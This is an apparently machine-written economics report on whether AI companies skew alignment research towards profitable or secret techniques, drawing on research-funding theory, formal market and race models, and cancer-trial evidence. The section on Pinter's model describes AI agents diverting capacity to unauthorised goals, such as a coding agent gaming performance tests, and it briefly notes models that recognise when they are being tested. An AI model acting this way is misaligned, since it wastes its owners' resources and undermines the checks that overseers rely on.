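# Do AI companies favour alignment techniques they can profit from?

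## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

AI safety research is technical work that aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users want, and to keep them from causing serious harm through accident or misuse. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes do some of it. Much of the rest happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A recurring argument is that, because these companies also sell products, they fund safety techniques that improve those products or that they can keep to themselves, and neglect techniques that would mainly benefit others.

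An old problem in the economics of research underlies the argument. A company that discovers a safety technique pays for all the research, including salaries, computing time and failed projects. Once the technique is public, a rival can adopt it at little cost. The public benefits whenever any company's systems become safer, but pays the discoverer nothing. Narrow self-interest would seem to give companies little reason to do such research, yet they do a good deal of it.

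### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues illustrate the four combinations in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* with an oil reserve (rival and excludable), a satellite network (excludable only), ocean fish stocks (rival only) and a stable climate (neither). Knowledge is always non-rival, since ten companies can use a training method as easily as one can. How excludable it is depends on how well secrecy, patents or technical barriers keep others out.

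A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to parties who did not pay for it. *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) explains that spillovers raise the return to society without raising the return to the firm. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's total value that the paying firm captures, and it can be tiny. *Promoting Research and Development*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of James Watson and Francis Crick, who received a minute fraction of the economic benefits that flowed from the structure of DNA.

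Two economists with ties to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out what this means for research. Richard Nelson's 1959 article "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" dealt with work that seeks understanding without a particular application in mind. The results are unpredictable and often prove useful far from where the work began, so much of their value goes to people other than the firm that paid for it. As Albuquerque (2008) summarises the conclusion in *Apresentação*, private firms on their own would therefore invest too little in such work, and universities are better suited to it because they have reasons to spread results quickly.

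Nelson also saw an exception. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes his example of Du Pont, the chemical company, where Wallace Carothers explored a new field of chemistry with no practical objective. Du Pont bet that almost any chemical breakthrough would be worth something to a company like itself, and the work led to nylon. An AI company that sells one general-purpose model to every industry may resemble Du Pont more than a narrow specialist. If so, it captures more of the value of its basic research than the simple argument implies.

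Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to all kinds of invention in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He describes invention as the production of information, which is an awkward commodity. Buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. Any buyer can also reproduce it cheaply and destroy the seller's monopoly. Even a firm that uses the information without selling it reveals part of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

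Patents help only in part, because no workable patent law could track all the payments a discoverer would be owed. Arrow gives the example of elaborate tests which show that some metal resists high heat. Everyone who used that property would owe the discoverer something, as would a second inventor who heard of the discovery and tested related metals, and anyone who profited from the second inventor's results.

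Arrow expected firms to underinvest in research because it is risky, because they can capture only part of its value, and because a piece of information costs the same to produce however many people use it. He expected the shortfall to be greater for more basic research, whose only output is an input to further research. This second prediction matters most for AI safety because it concerns the proportions among kinds of research as well as the total. Arrow also argued that, to the extent that a firm does capture the value of its information, the information is underused. A company that could keep a safety technique to itself would have a good reason to invent it, but its rivals' users would not benefit from it.

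Nearly half a century later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written but corrected his assumption that nobody could patent the findings of basic science. Courts now interpret the law to allow patents on many of them. Excludability therefore depends on law and custom as well as on the nature of a finding.

### The kinds of safety research, and where they fall

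Six families of technique matter here. Preference tuning trains a model on human or AI judgements of which answers are better, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Robustness research tries to improve a system's worst-case behaviour on unusual inputs, including prompts attackers write to bypass its refusals. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tends to misbehave. Threat research shows how AI systems could cause harm but does not itself provide a fix. One of its tools is the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, to study the trait and its remedies.

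A company might favour an alignment technique because it has product value, meaning that it raises revenue or makes the company's own systems more useful, or because rivals cannot easily obtain it. People often confuse these reasons, but invented figures can show the difference. Suppose a technique costs 10 to develop and would earn its developer 15 if no competitor had it. If the technique stays secret, the firm goes ahead. If rivals copy it within months and prices fall, the developer may earn only 6, and the project loses money even though customers are better off. Now suppose another technique costs 10, earns its developer 2 and prevents 50 in harm to outsiders. A profit-seeking firm turns it down whether or not it could keep it secret.

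Secrecy is worth having only where there is product value to protect, so the usual wording of the claim, that companies favour techniques that improve their products *or* can be kept secret, is too loose. The economic argument predicts that companies will put the most effort into techniques that meet both conditions and little into any with low product value. It makes no definite prediction about techniques that are valuable but easy to copy, because the effort companies put into those depends on how fast rivals copy and how hard they compete.

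The grid below places the six families by these two properties. A question mark shows a doubtful placement.

| | Hard to keep from rivals | Easier to keep from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| High product value | Preference tuning as a general method | Refusal training (?); robustness (?); the data behind preference tuning |
| Low product value | Threat research; shared safety evaluations | Interpretability (?); in-house safety evaluations (?) |

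Preference tuning spans the top row. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of RLHF in 2017 and other developers copied it, but a company can still keep secret the judgements it has paid people to make. The popularity of preference tuning therefore fits the part of the claim about product value much better than the part about secrecy.

Refusal training appeals to businesses that do not want their chatbots to embarrass them, but a model that refuses too much drives customers away. Rivals can also learn what a model refuses by prompting it. Robustness has a similar appeal to customers, and its details are easier to keep secret than a general method, but much of the benefit goes to people an attacker would otherwise have harmed.

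Interpretability is the hardest to place. It might one day help engineers find faults in a product, which would put it in the top row. A company could also keep its interpretability tools in-house. Companies that publish them are choosing to, so publication is poor evidence that they couldn't have kept the tools secret.

Threat research presents a different problem. If a firm keeps a warning to itself, the warning protects nobody else and loses most of its value to society. The warning may even make the firm's products less valuable. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may stop companies from thoroughly studying or publicising findings that could hurt their products' adoption or regulatory treatment. Evaluations have the same problem when the results are bad.

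### Too little research, or the wrong mix

The claim is that companies' safety research has a distorted mix, meaning the wrong proportions among its kinds, whatever the total. This is easy to confuse with underinvestment, which means less safety research in total than would be best for society. Suppose the best outcome were 100 units of research, with 40 on training methods, 30 on interpretability and 30 on evaluations and threats. Companies that did 20, 15 and 15 units would have the right mix but would be underinvesting by half. If they did 80, 15 and 5 instead, the total would be right, but too much of it would go to training methods and too little to the other two.

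Most of the economic writing on AI safety supports a different complaint, that companies invest too little in safety overall. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may under-provide safety because companies bear its costs but cannot capture all its benefits. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects AI developers to do too little safety research because of large spillovers and upfront fixed costs. Both arguments may well be right, but spillovers that affected every kind of safety research equally would reduce the total without changing the mix much. The mix would be distorted only if firms captured a larger share of the value from some kinds of research than from others, and spent accordingly.

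Even a technique with obvious product value can be underfunded. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model in which an AI provider may underinvest in safety training that its business customers want, because their fees do not fully compensate it for the training. Preference tuning could in principle receive too little money and still take too large a share of alignment funding.

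An economy can put nearly the right share of its resources into research and still divide them badly between basic and applied work. Akcigit and colleagues found this pattern when they built a model of an economy with both kinds of research and fitted it to data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. They estimated that 68% of the spillovers from basic research across industries brought no return to the firms that produced them. Yet the share of resources that went to research was not much larger in the socially best outcome than in the market outcome. The market produced too little basic research and too much applied research, and a uniform subsidy for private research made the excess of applied work worse. The direction of this imbalance came from the data, because in a simplified version of the model firms could overinvest or underinvest in either kind.

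Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, argues more generally that markets can push technology in the wrong direction. He combines data from several studies with rough estimates of external costs and profit margins to suggest that the distortions are substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy. These results show that a distorted mix is a real possibility in AI safety, but they come from other industries, so they can't establish that it has happened.

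### Other reasons for the same pattern

If companies do turn out to spend heavily on preference tuning and lightly on threat research, profit is one possible explanation. Another is that researchers go where they can make progress, and preference tuning offers quick feedback on models that already exist. Evaluation, by contrast, has been getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. If tractability explains the pattern, researchers with nothing to sell should make much the same choices.

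The values of founders and staff push against the profit motive, towards work that earns nothing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. However, it leaves values out of its analysis of incentives because it is unclear which kinds of research they would favour, and because profit may matter more as the stakes grow.

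The incentives they did analyse were reputation, regulation and usefulness. Usefulness is close to what this report calls product value. A reputation for safety attracts customers and talented staff, and the need to recruit gives a company a selfish reason to let researchers publish work that rivals can use. Regulation can make an unprofitable technique worth having. For instance, rules that require companies to explain automated decisions would give them a reason to do some interpretability work.

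The version of the claim worth testing is that product value and protection from rivals drive the mix of alignment techniques a company funds, with reputation, recruitment and regulation treated as competing explanations. Firms also capture the benefits of reputation, easier hiring and smoother dealings with regulators, so these add to appropriability in the broad sense. But if the claim counts them, no pattern of spending could refute it. Heavy spending on preference tuning would confirm it because of product value, and heavy spending on open interpretability would confirm it because of recruitment.

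A separate difficulty is that some findings are dangerous to publish, which limits what outsiders can see. Delaney and colleagues point out that some work on robustness is safer unpublished because it could help attackers defeat the defences, whereas interpretability work is relatively harmless to publish. Companies may also withhold safety results that would help competitors build more capable systems. Either motive can leave the same gap in the public record, so a company may be doing a lot of work on a topic even if it publishes few papers about it.

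### What a good test needs

A good test would measure spending and staffing as well as publications. It would rate each technique's product value, and how well a company could keep others from using it, before looking at how much companies spend on it. Otherwise it would be too easy to assume that whatever they funded must have been profitable. The most useful cases are those where the explanations lead to different predictions, such as a technique that became commercially valuable without becoming easier, or a line of work that a company spends heavily on despite its low product value.

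Researchers outside the companies are an obvious comparison group, but they are not neutral. Academics have to publish, and many cannot get access to the largest models. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits academics for both reasons. If universities do proportionally more of it than companies, academic incentives may explain part of the gap.

Evidence of this sort could show that profit affects the mix of alignment research. Whether the mix is distorted depends on what it should be, and there is no agreed benchmark for that. In principle, resources should go to each kind of research until a little more of any one would do as much good as a little more of any other. Arrow thought such calculations were tenuous even for ordinary inventions, because nobody knows in advance what research will find. The best he could hope for was to estimate future returns from past ones.

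Akcigit and colleagues could attempt a benchmark because they could draw on French firms' balance sheets and on patent citations. AI safety has no comparable record of returns. Much of the benefit would be disasters that never happen, and researchers disagree about which disasters are likely and which techniques would prevent them. Delaney and colleagues did not assess how promising each approach is, so their figures show where companies publish little but not whether they should publish more.

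Companies also don't have to reproduce the ideal mix by themselves. Nelson came to think that universities and public laboratories had always been part of the research system, and that it was a mistake to treat them as mere patches for market failure. On that view, some specialisation is healthy. A company that did no interpretability research would cause no shortage if universities already did enough, but its neglect would matter a great deal if only companies had the models and computing power to do the work well.

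## Economic models of which safety work a company will fund

A company that spends another million dollars on safety may improve its product, and may prevent harm that it would otherwise have paid for through lawsuits, lost customers or tighter regulation. Customers, rivals and the public share in both gains. A small model helps to separate what the company gets from what everyone gets.

### A model with two kinds of benefit

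Suppose a firm spends a million dollars on a technique that creates product value P and reduces harm by H, both measured in millions of dollars. The firm keeps a share e of the product value, and the rest goes to customers and to rivals who copy the technique. The firm would have borne a share t of the prevented harm. Its return is therefore eP + tH, and society's return is P + H.

The share t is probably small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The table uses only invented figures and assumes that the firm bears five cents of each dollar of harm (t = 0.05).

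| | P | e | H | Return to the firm | Return to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning, kept secret | 10 | 0.8 | 4 | 8.2 | 14 |
| Threat research, published | 0 | none to keep | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Society gains more from the threat research, but the firm gains eight times as much from preference tuning as from threat research. It captures 59% of the total value of preference tuning and 5% of the value of threat research. This share is called appropriability, and in this model it is the average of e and t, weighted by P and H. Because e and t differ, the firm funds a distorted mix of work rather than simply underinvesting.

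The firm's ranking is hard to overturn. The firm would still favour preference tuning even if rivals copied so much of it that the firm kept only 9% of its product value. If only t changed, it would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.5 before threat research looked equally attractive. In this example, secrecy therefore matters much less than whether the technique has any product value. The weak point is H, which nobody knows how to measure. If the threat research prevented 10 of harm instead of 20, society would also rank preference tuning first.

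Returns on each technique fall as the easy discoveries run out, so even the top-ranked technique shouldn't get the whole budget. If the return on an extra million is inversely proportional to the amount already spent on that technique, the firm would put about 89% of its budget into preference tuning, while the best share for society would be about 41%.

### When it pays to publish

The model also implies a rule for which techniques a company will publish. Publication lets rivals use the technique, which prevents extra harm D in their systems, but the firm loses L of its product advantage. The firm earns eP + tH if it keeps the technique secret and eP − L + t(H + D) if it publishes, so it gains from publishing when tD is greater than L.

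In the preference tuning example, if publication cut the firm's share of the product value from 0.8 to 0.3, the firm would lose 5. With t at 0.05, rivals' use of the technique would have to prevent more than 100 of harm to offset that loss, 25 times what the technique prevents in the firm's own systems. The firm loses nothing by publishing threat research with no product value, so any reduction in harm is reason enough to publish it.

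We should therefore expect companies to publish work with little product value freely and hold back more valuable work. This makes published papers a misleading guide to spending. Suppose a company spends $90 million on preference tuning and publishes a tenth of that work, and spends $10 million on threat research and publishes nine-tenths of it. Its papers would represent $9 million of each, so an outsider counting them would see a balanced programme. Paper counts may therefore understate the bias towards profitable work. A company can also publish all its threat research and still do very little of it, because the rule covers only work that has already been funded.

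The rule has exceptions. L is above zero for threat research if a warning would hurt the company's own sales, and D is negative if attackers would learn more than defenders. The rule also leaves out recruitment and reputation. If rivals would soon work out a technique themselves, publishing it loses the company little of its advantage, however valuable the technique is.

### Whose goals the system serves

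The division between P and H depends on whom a system is supposed to serve. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effect on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

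They illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with two invented developers. Ted builds a system to screen job applicants and removes race from the data to avoid racial bias. The system still makes biased decisions, based on names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He learns that it greatly increases political polarisation but does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what Mark asked but harms society.

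Customers will pay for direct alignment, but they have much less reason to pay for the part of social alignment that protects strangers. Korinek and Balwit therefore expect social alignment to need outside intervention through laws, social norms and other forms of governance.

The match with P and H is imperfect, though. Fixing Ted's system would also help the applicants it treats unfairly, so work that a customer pays for can prevent a good deal of harm to others. But making Mark's system better at its job would probably worsen the polarisation, making H negative.

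The distinction also does not sort techniques into profitable and unprofitable ones. Preference tuning can make a model more obedient to its operator or teach it to refuse when the operator wants to hurt someone. Interpretability could uncover a fault that annoys customers or one that endangers the public. If profit drives the choice of research, it should influence what companies use each technique for as well as how much they spend on it.

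### A market for everyday safety

Korinek and Balwit treat the developer and the operator as one party for simplicity. In practice, many businesses rent a model from one of a few large providers. Tsoy models this arrangement with one provider and at least two competing businesses. The running example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines or lose reputation when such accidents happen. The provider bears none of these losses directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model.

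Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. It bargains with each business separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each business decides how much extra safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The businesses compete by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the model from the last step backwards.

Each unit a business produces costs a + b/x^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b scales the penalty for imperfect training, x is the effective amount of safety data, and β sets how quickly more data reduces the penalty. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the penalty. A business's own data counts in full towards x. The provider's data helps all the businesses but is less relevant to each one, so n examples count only as n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's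 examples are worth 100 of the business's own.

The provider may underinvest in safety training because its fees capture only part of the gain. Suppose it gets half the gain through subscriptions and ρ is 0.5. Tsoy's formulas then imply that it does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's total profit, provided the businesses still do some training themselves. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they can't arrange this because each negotiates separately.

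In this case the finished products are no less safe, because the businesses make up the shortfall. Each pays for training that the provider could have done once for all of them. The provider determines the final level of safety only when it does all the training. It may then do less or more than would maximise the industry's profit, because competition among the businesses raises what they will pay for safety.

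That competition also leads the businesses to do more safety training than would maximise industry profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, which is a gain for that business but not for the industry as a whole. For instance, with five businesses selling moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's measure of similarity, where 1 means identical products), a cut in one business's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that business as to the industry.

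With the same figures, the companies still do less safety training than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is the industry's profits plus customers' gains from the goods they buy. In a more competitive market, they could exceed that level. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Counting that harm raises the best level of safety training if training can prevent most of it. Otherwise it may not, because safer models also make production cheaper, and higher output brings more accidents.

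The example also gives a value for L, the advantage a firm loses when it publishes. If one of the five businesses found a way to cut accident costs and shared it with its four rivals, it would lose about 57% of what the discovery was worth to it. For everyday errors, competition gives businesses as much reason to withhold safety improvements from others as to make their own products safer.

Tsoy mostly treats safety as a single quantity, but one extension allows several safety properties, each with its own penalty. This extension comes closest to predicting the mix of safety work that firms will fund. Firms decide how much to invest in each property separately, and they invest more when the penalty is larger. If β is 1, a firm acting alone collects twice as much data for a property whose failures cost it four times as much. Firms don't invest in a property whose failures cost them nothing,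 however much those failures harm outsiders.

The effect of liability on safety depends on whether it raises the combined costs of the provider and its business customers. If a regulator moves some existing liability from the customers to the provider, Tsoy finds no change in safety, because the provider passes the cost back through its fees. New liability increases investment in safety training if the training can prevent most of the accidents covered. Rival providers and free models reduce what the provider can charge, but they need not change the amount of safety training as long as switching providers is costly.

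These results apply to lower-impact errors that more data and training can reduce, such as toxic language or bad advice. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model includes only work that resembles preference tuning or refusal training, and no threat research. It therefore explains why companies fund safety that customers notice, but not how much they would spend on other safety work.

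### Paying to check the work

Some less visible safety work may also have product value. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents divert part of that capacity to something the owner did not ask for. A coding agent, for example, might spend it on passing performance tests without delivering the software its owner needs. This wastes the owner's money. It also raises the risk of a loss that would hit every firm, and no single owner accounts for its own effect on that risk.

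Pinter gives each agent an objective with two parts, the firm's profit and a score for the unauthorised task. Market prices partly restrain the agents. When they divert more capacity to the unauthorised task, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, so the agents have more incentive to do it.

The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint, because it reduces expected profits but does not change the score. The economy can therefore end up in more than one state. With one set of parameters, agents divert 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much diversion everyone expects.

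Owners in the model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that an agent cannot easily game. Pinter finds that they don't necessarily buy too little of it, even though some of the benefit goes to other firms. When all firms verify more, useful production expands, wages rise, and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Without the common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off. With the common risk, such a cut could leave them better or worse off. It does help if all firms together move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification.

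Verification has much in common with safety evaluation, so the model gives a reason to doubt that in-house evaluations have low product value. A company that sells or uses agents wants to know whether the agents are doing the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the means of verifying AI output as a lasting competitive advantage in a market full of cheap, unchecked work. This gives companies a reason to fund evaluation and to keep it private. The paper also predicts that firms in lightly regulated markets will skimp on verification and leave others to bear the early failures, until lawsuits or a collapse in reputation force a change.

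Pinter's model covers the choice between AI capacity and verification, so it bears on how much firms spend on safety and only indirectly on how they divide that spending. It has no obvious counterpart to threat research.

### What race models leave out

Much of the recent theory concerns companies that compete to build powerful AI first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of building AGI first but leaves less for safety.

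If the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer.

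Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the race. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Gan borrows a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three racing labs then pass through the dangerous period in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen that period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

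In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. But the labs respond by going faster, so it falls only to 66%. An estimate of H that ignored this response would be too high.

These models reveal little about the mix of safety work a company will fund. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, safety is a single use of resources, so a firm that spent all its safety money on refusal training would look the same as one that spent it all on model organisms. Gan holds each lab's safety effort at 5% of its computing power and varies that figure only as a check. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that safety advances at a fixed rate that firms cannot influence. To address the mix, a race model would need at least two kinds of safety work with different benefits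 to the firm.

A company in a hurry seems likely to drop the safety work that doesn't help its next product, but this doesn't follow from any of these models. Experimental evidence doesn't establish this either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. They chose only between safe and unsafe development, so the experiment could not show which kinds of safety work they would have dropped first.

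### Whether a shared disaster encourages sharing

A serious accident at one AI company could expose all of them to public anger and strict regulation. If so, every company has a selfish reason to make its rivals' systems safer, and publishing safety research would be a way to do it with little sacrifice. In the small model, this shared exposure increases the share of the harm caused by rivals that a firm bears. Suppose again that the firm would lose 5 in competitive advantage by publishing a technique, and that rivals' use of it would prevent 20 of harm. The firm would publish if it expected to bear more than a quarter of that harm.

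A company usually has little to gain from preventing its rivals' ordinary mistakes. A travel agency gains customers when a competitor's chatbot makes an embarrassing error, and in Tsoy's model a business's profits rise with its rivals' costs. A company benefits from preventing rivals' accidents only when people would blame the whole industry or the accidents would be bad enough to ruin everyone.

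Fudenberg and Koh give the best theoretical support for the idea in the case of disasters. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI. If the more advanced firm advances beyond what current safety measures can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, so a firm that tries to avoid disaster for its own sake also protects its rival. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are both stable outcomes. When the risk is high enough, all-out racing is no longer stable but restraint still is, even without government intervention.

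Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also model a catastrophe that hurts every firm, whichever one causes it, but they reach the gloomier conclusion that the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Much of the disagreement arises because the models make different assumptions about whether firms can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch their rivals and continually adjust their speed, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. They describe Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model as one in which firms decide once and for all. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before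 its rival notices. Real companies can see each other's released products but know much less about their rivals' unreleased work.

Restraint is also different from sharing safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's result supports openness about how capable a company's systems are, which a company can practise without publishing any safety techniques. Gan studies publication, but of findings that make AI more capable. If every lab published these immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Gan does not show that a lab would choose to publish if its rivals did not.

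Companies that would all benefit from safety research may still disagree about who should pay for it. Suppose that four equal companies would together bear 40% of the harm from a disaster, and that a piece of threat research would prevent 20 units of harm. The research is worth 8 units to the four companies together and 2 to each. Any of them would gladly publish the results, but each would rather another company did the work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats responsible development in general as a collective-action problem of this sort, and finds that companies' incentives to develop responsibly appear weaker in AI than in other industries.

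Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also find free-riding in the timing of releases. Firms may delay a release to learn from their rivals' experiments. When being first brings an advantage, they may instead release too early. This can happen even if the policy that maximises their joint profits would also be best for society, because each firm can do better by departing from that policy.

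Shared blame is therefore a better reason to publish safety research than to fund it. Its influence is also hard to detect in what companies publish. Open threat research fits the shared-blame argument, but it fits the simple publishing rule equally well, since the company had no product advantage to lose. The evidence for shared blame would be stronger if a company gave its rivals a safety technique that its customers were paying for and that those rivals could not easily have developed themselves at the time.

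## Evidence from medicine and industrial research

Economic models show how profit could distort the mix of safety research, but not whether it does. Nobody has run a causal test on AI companies. The closest evidence comes from older industries, especially medicine, where economists can compare the diseases people have with the treatments firms test.

There is more evidence on the total amount of research than on the mix. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen studied how American companies' research affected other firms. They separated two effects by measuring how close companies were in the technologies they patented and in the markets they served. Research helped firms that worked on similar technologies and took customers from firms that sold similar products. The help outweighed the harm, and the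 return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that did the research.

This is an average over all kinds of research, so it supports the claim that companies invest too little in research overall, but it doesn't show that they fund a distorted mix of research. The harm to rivals could still affect the mix, because a company could spend too much on techniques that win customers from competitors while spending too little on research overall.

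### Cancer treatments that take too long to test

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* whether drug companies neglect treatments that take many years to test. An American patent lasts 20 years, and companies almost always file before trials in patients begin, because a competitor might otherwise file first. The trials therefore use up part of the patent's term. A three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, and an 18-year trial leaves two. A 1984 law restores up to five years of protection for some drugs, which only partly solves the problem.

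Society also prefers quick results, so a preference for short trials doesn't prove that firms are choosing badly. The distortion arises because delay reduces the firm's gains from a drug by a larger proportion than society's. Patients keep benefiting after the patent expires, but the firm's monopoly profits end.

In the simplest version of the model, the firm's monopoly covers a share 1 − δ^(T − t) of the drug's useful life, where T is the length of the patent, t is the time needed to reach the market, and δ is the value of a year's use relative to the year before, after allowing for interest and the risk that something better comes along. If δ is 0.95, the share is 58% after a three-year trial and 10% after an 18-year trial. If managers are also impatient and discount each year by a further 5%, the full formula gives 36% and 4%, so impatience and the patent term reinforce each other.

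This is hard to test, because nobody can count the drugs that firms never developed. Cancer trials offer one way to do it. Regulators usually want evidence that a treatment extends life, so trials take longer when patients live longer. A privately sponsored trial for advanced prostate cancer took three years. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that had not spread.

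Budish and colleagues combined survival records with a registry of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011, sorting cancers into 201 groups by type and stage. Cancers that had spread to distant organs, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers that had not spread, with a rate of about 70%, had just over 6,000. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken this association.

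Firms might have avoided early-stage cancers because demand was weaker or the science was harder. To test this, the economists used surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for survival. Regulators accept blood cell counts as evidence that a leukaemia drug works, so a trial can finish long before researchers know how long the patients will live. Blood cancers with higher survival did not have fewer trials. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should also have had more trials than other cancers where survival was short and surrogates saved little time, but they did not.

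That test shows that delay discourages research, but delay would also discourage a planner who cared only about patients. Comparing public and private sponsors comes closer to measuring a distortion. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and the number of privately funded trials by about 13%. Almost all trials lasting more than 20 years had public funding. Regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines for preventing cancer, and each relied either on a surrogate endpoint or mainly on public money.

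The economists also estimated the cost of long trials. Survival since 1973 had improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers. If survival for the others had improved as much, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 a year, that is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. This figure overstates the cost of the distortion because it includes the effect of delays that would also have deterred a public-spirited sponsor.

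*Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, published in Applied Clinical Trials, objects that the registry Budish and colleagues used is a biased subset of a larger database, ClinicalTrials.gov. The objection would be serious if the registry missed private trials of early-stage treatments more often than other private trials. Budish and colleagues lacked sponsorship data for about half their trials and assumed that the gaps did not vary with survival. However, they also found fewer drugs for cancers with higher survival in separate data on approvals, so the registry is less likely to have created the basic pattern. The article also objects that their totals are inconsistent, but the figures it compares are counts for different stages of cancer, not counts of all trials.

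The more important limitation for AI is that the study separates the effect of delay from the effects of demand and scientific difficulty, but does not distinguish between impatient managers and the patent clock as reasons why delay might hurt firms too much, since both would produce the same pattern.

### Discoveries that nobody can sell

The cancer study concerns research that pays off too late, but other research would earn its developer little even if it succeeded right away. In *The Continuum of Excludability and the Limits of Patents*, Kapczynski and Syed (2013) argue that patents steer money away from such work, because even a perfect patent would protect some discoveries far better than others. To profit from a patent, the owner has to find out who is using the discovery and make them pay. Whether that is possible depends on technology, on social norms such as privacy, and on institutions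 such as hospitals that keep records.

A drug company can charge for what it learns in trials because patients need the pill to benefit, but people can benefit from knowing that exercise protects the heart without buying anything. An inventor who could capture only 1% of a discovery's value would lose money on a discovery worth $100 million to society if it cost more than $1 million. Stronger patents could worsen the mix of research by raising the profits from drugs and drawing investment away from discoveries that patents cannot protect.

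The legal scholars Kapczynski and Syed support this with case studies. One concerns a checklist of basic hygiene steps for inserting the tubes that hospitals use to monitor intensive-care patients. Infections from these tubes killed nearly 30,000 Americans a year. In a trial, the checklist and related changes in working practices reduced infections by about two-thirds. A federal agency paid $1 million for the research. Even with a patent, the inventor would have struggled to find out which hospitals were using the checklist, although hospitals are easier to monitor than millions of individuals.

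In the 1980s, new medicines for high blood pressure took much of the market from older pills, although nobody had shown that the new ones worked better. In 2002 the older pills cost about $40, and some of the newer ones cost about $700. A government institute eventually compared the old and new drugs in a trial of more than 33,000 patients and found that the newer drugs were no better overall and in some respects worse.

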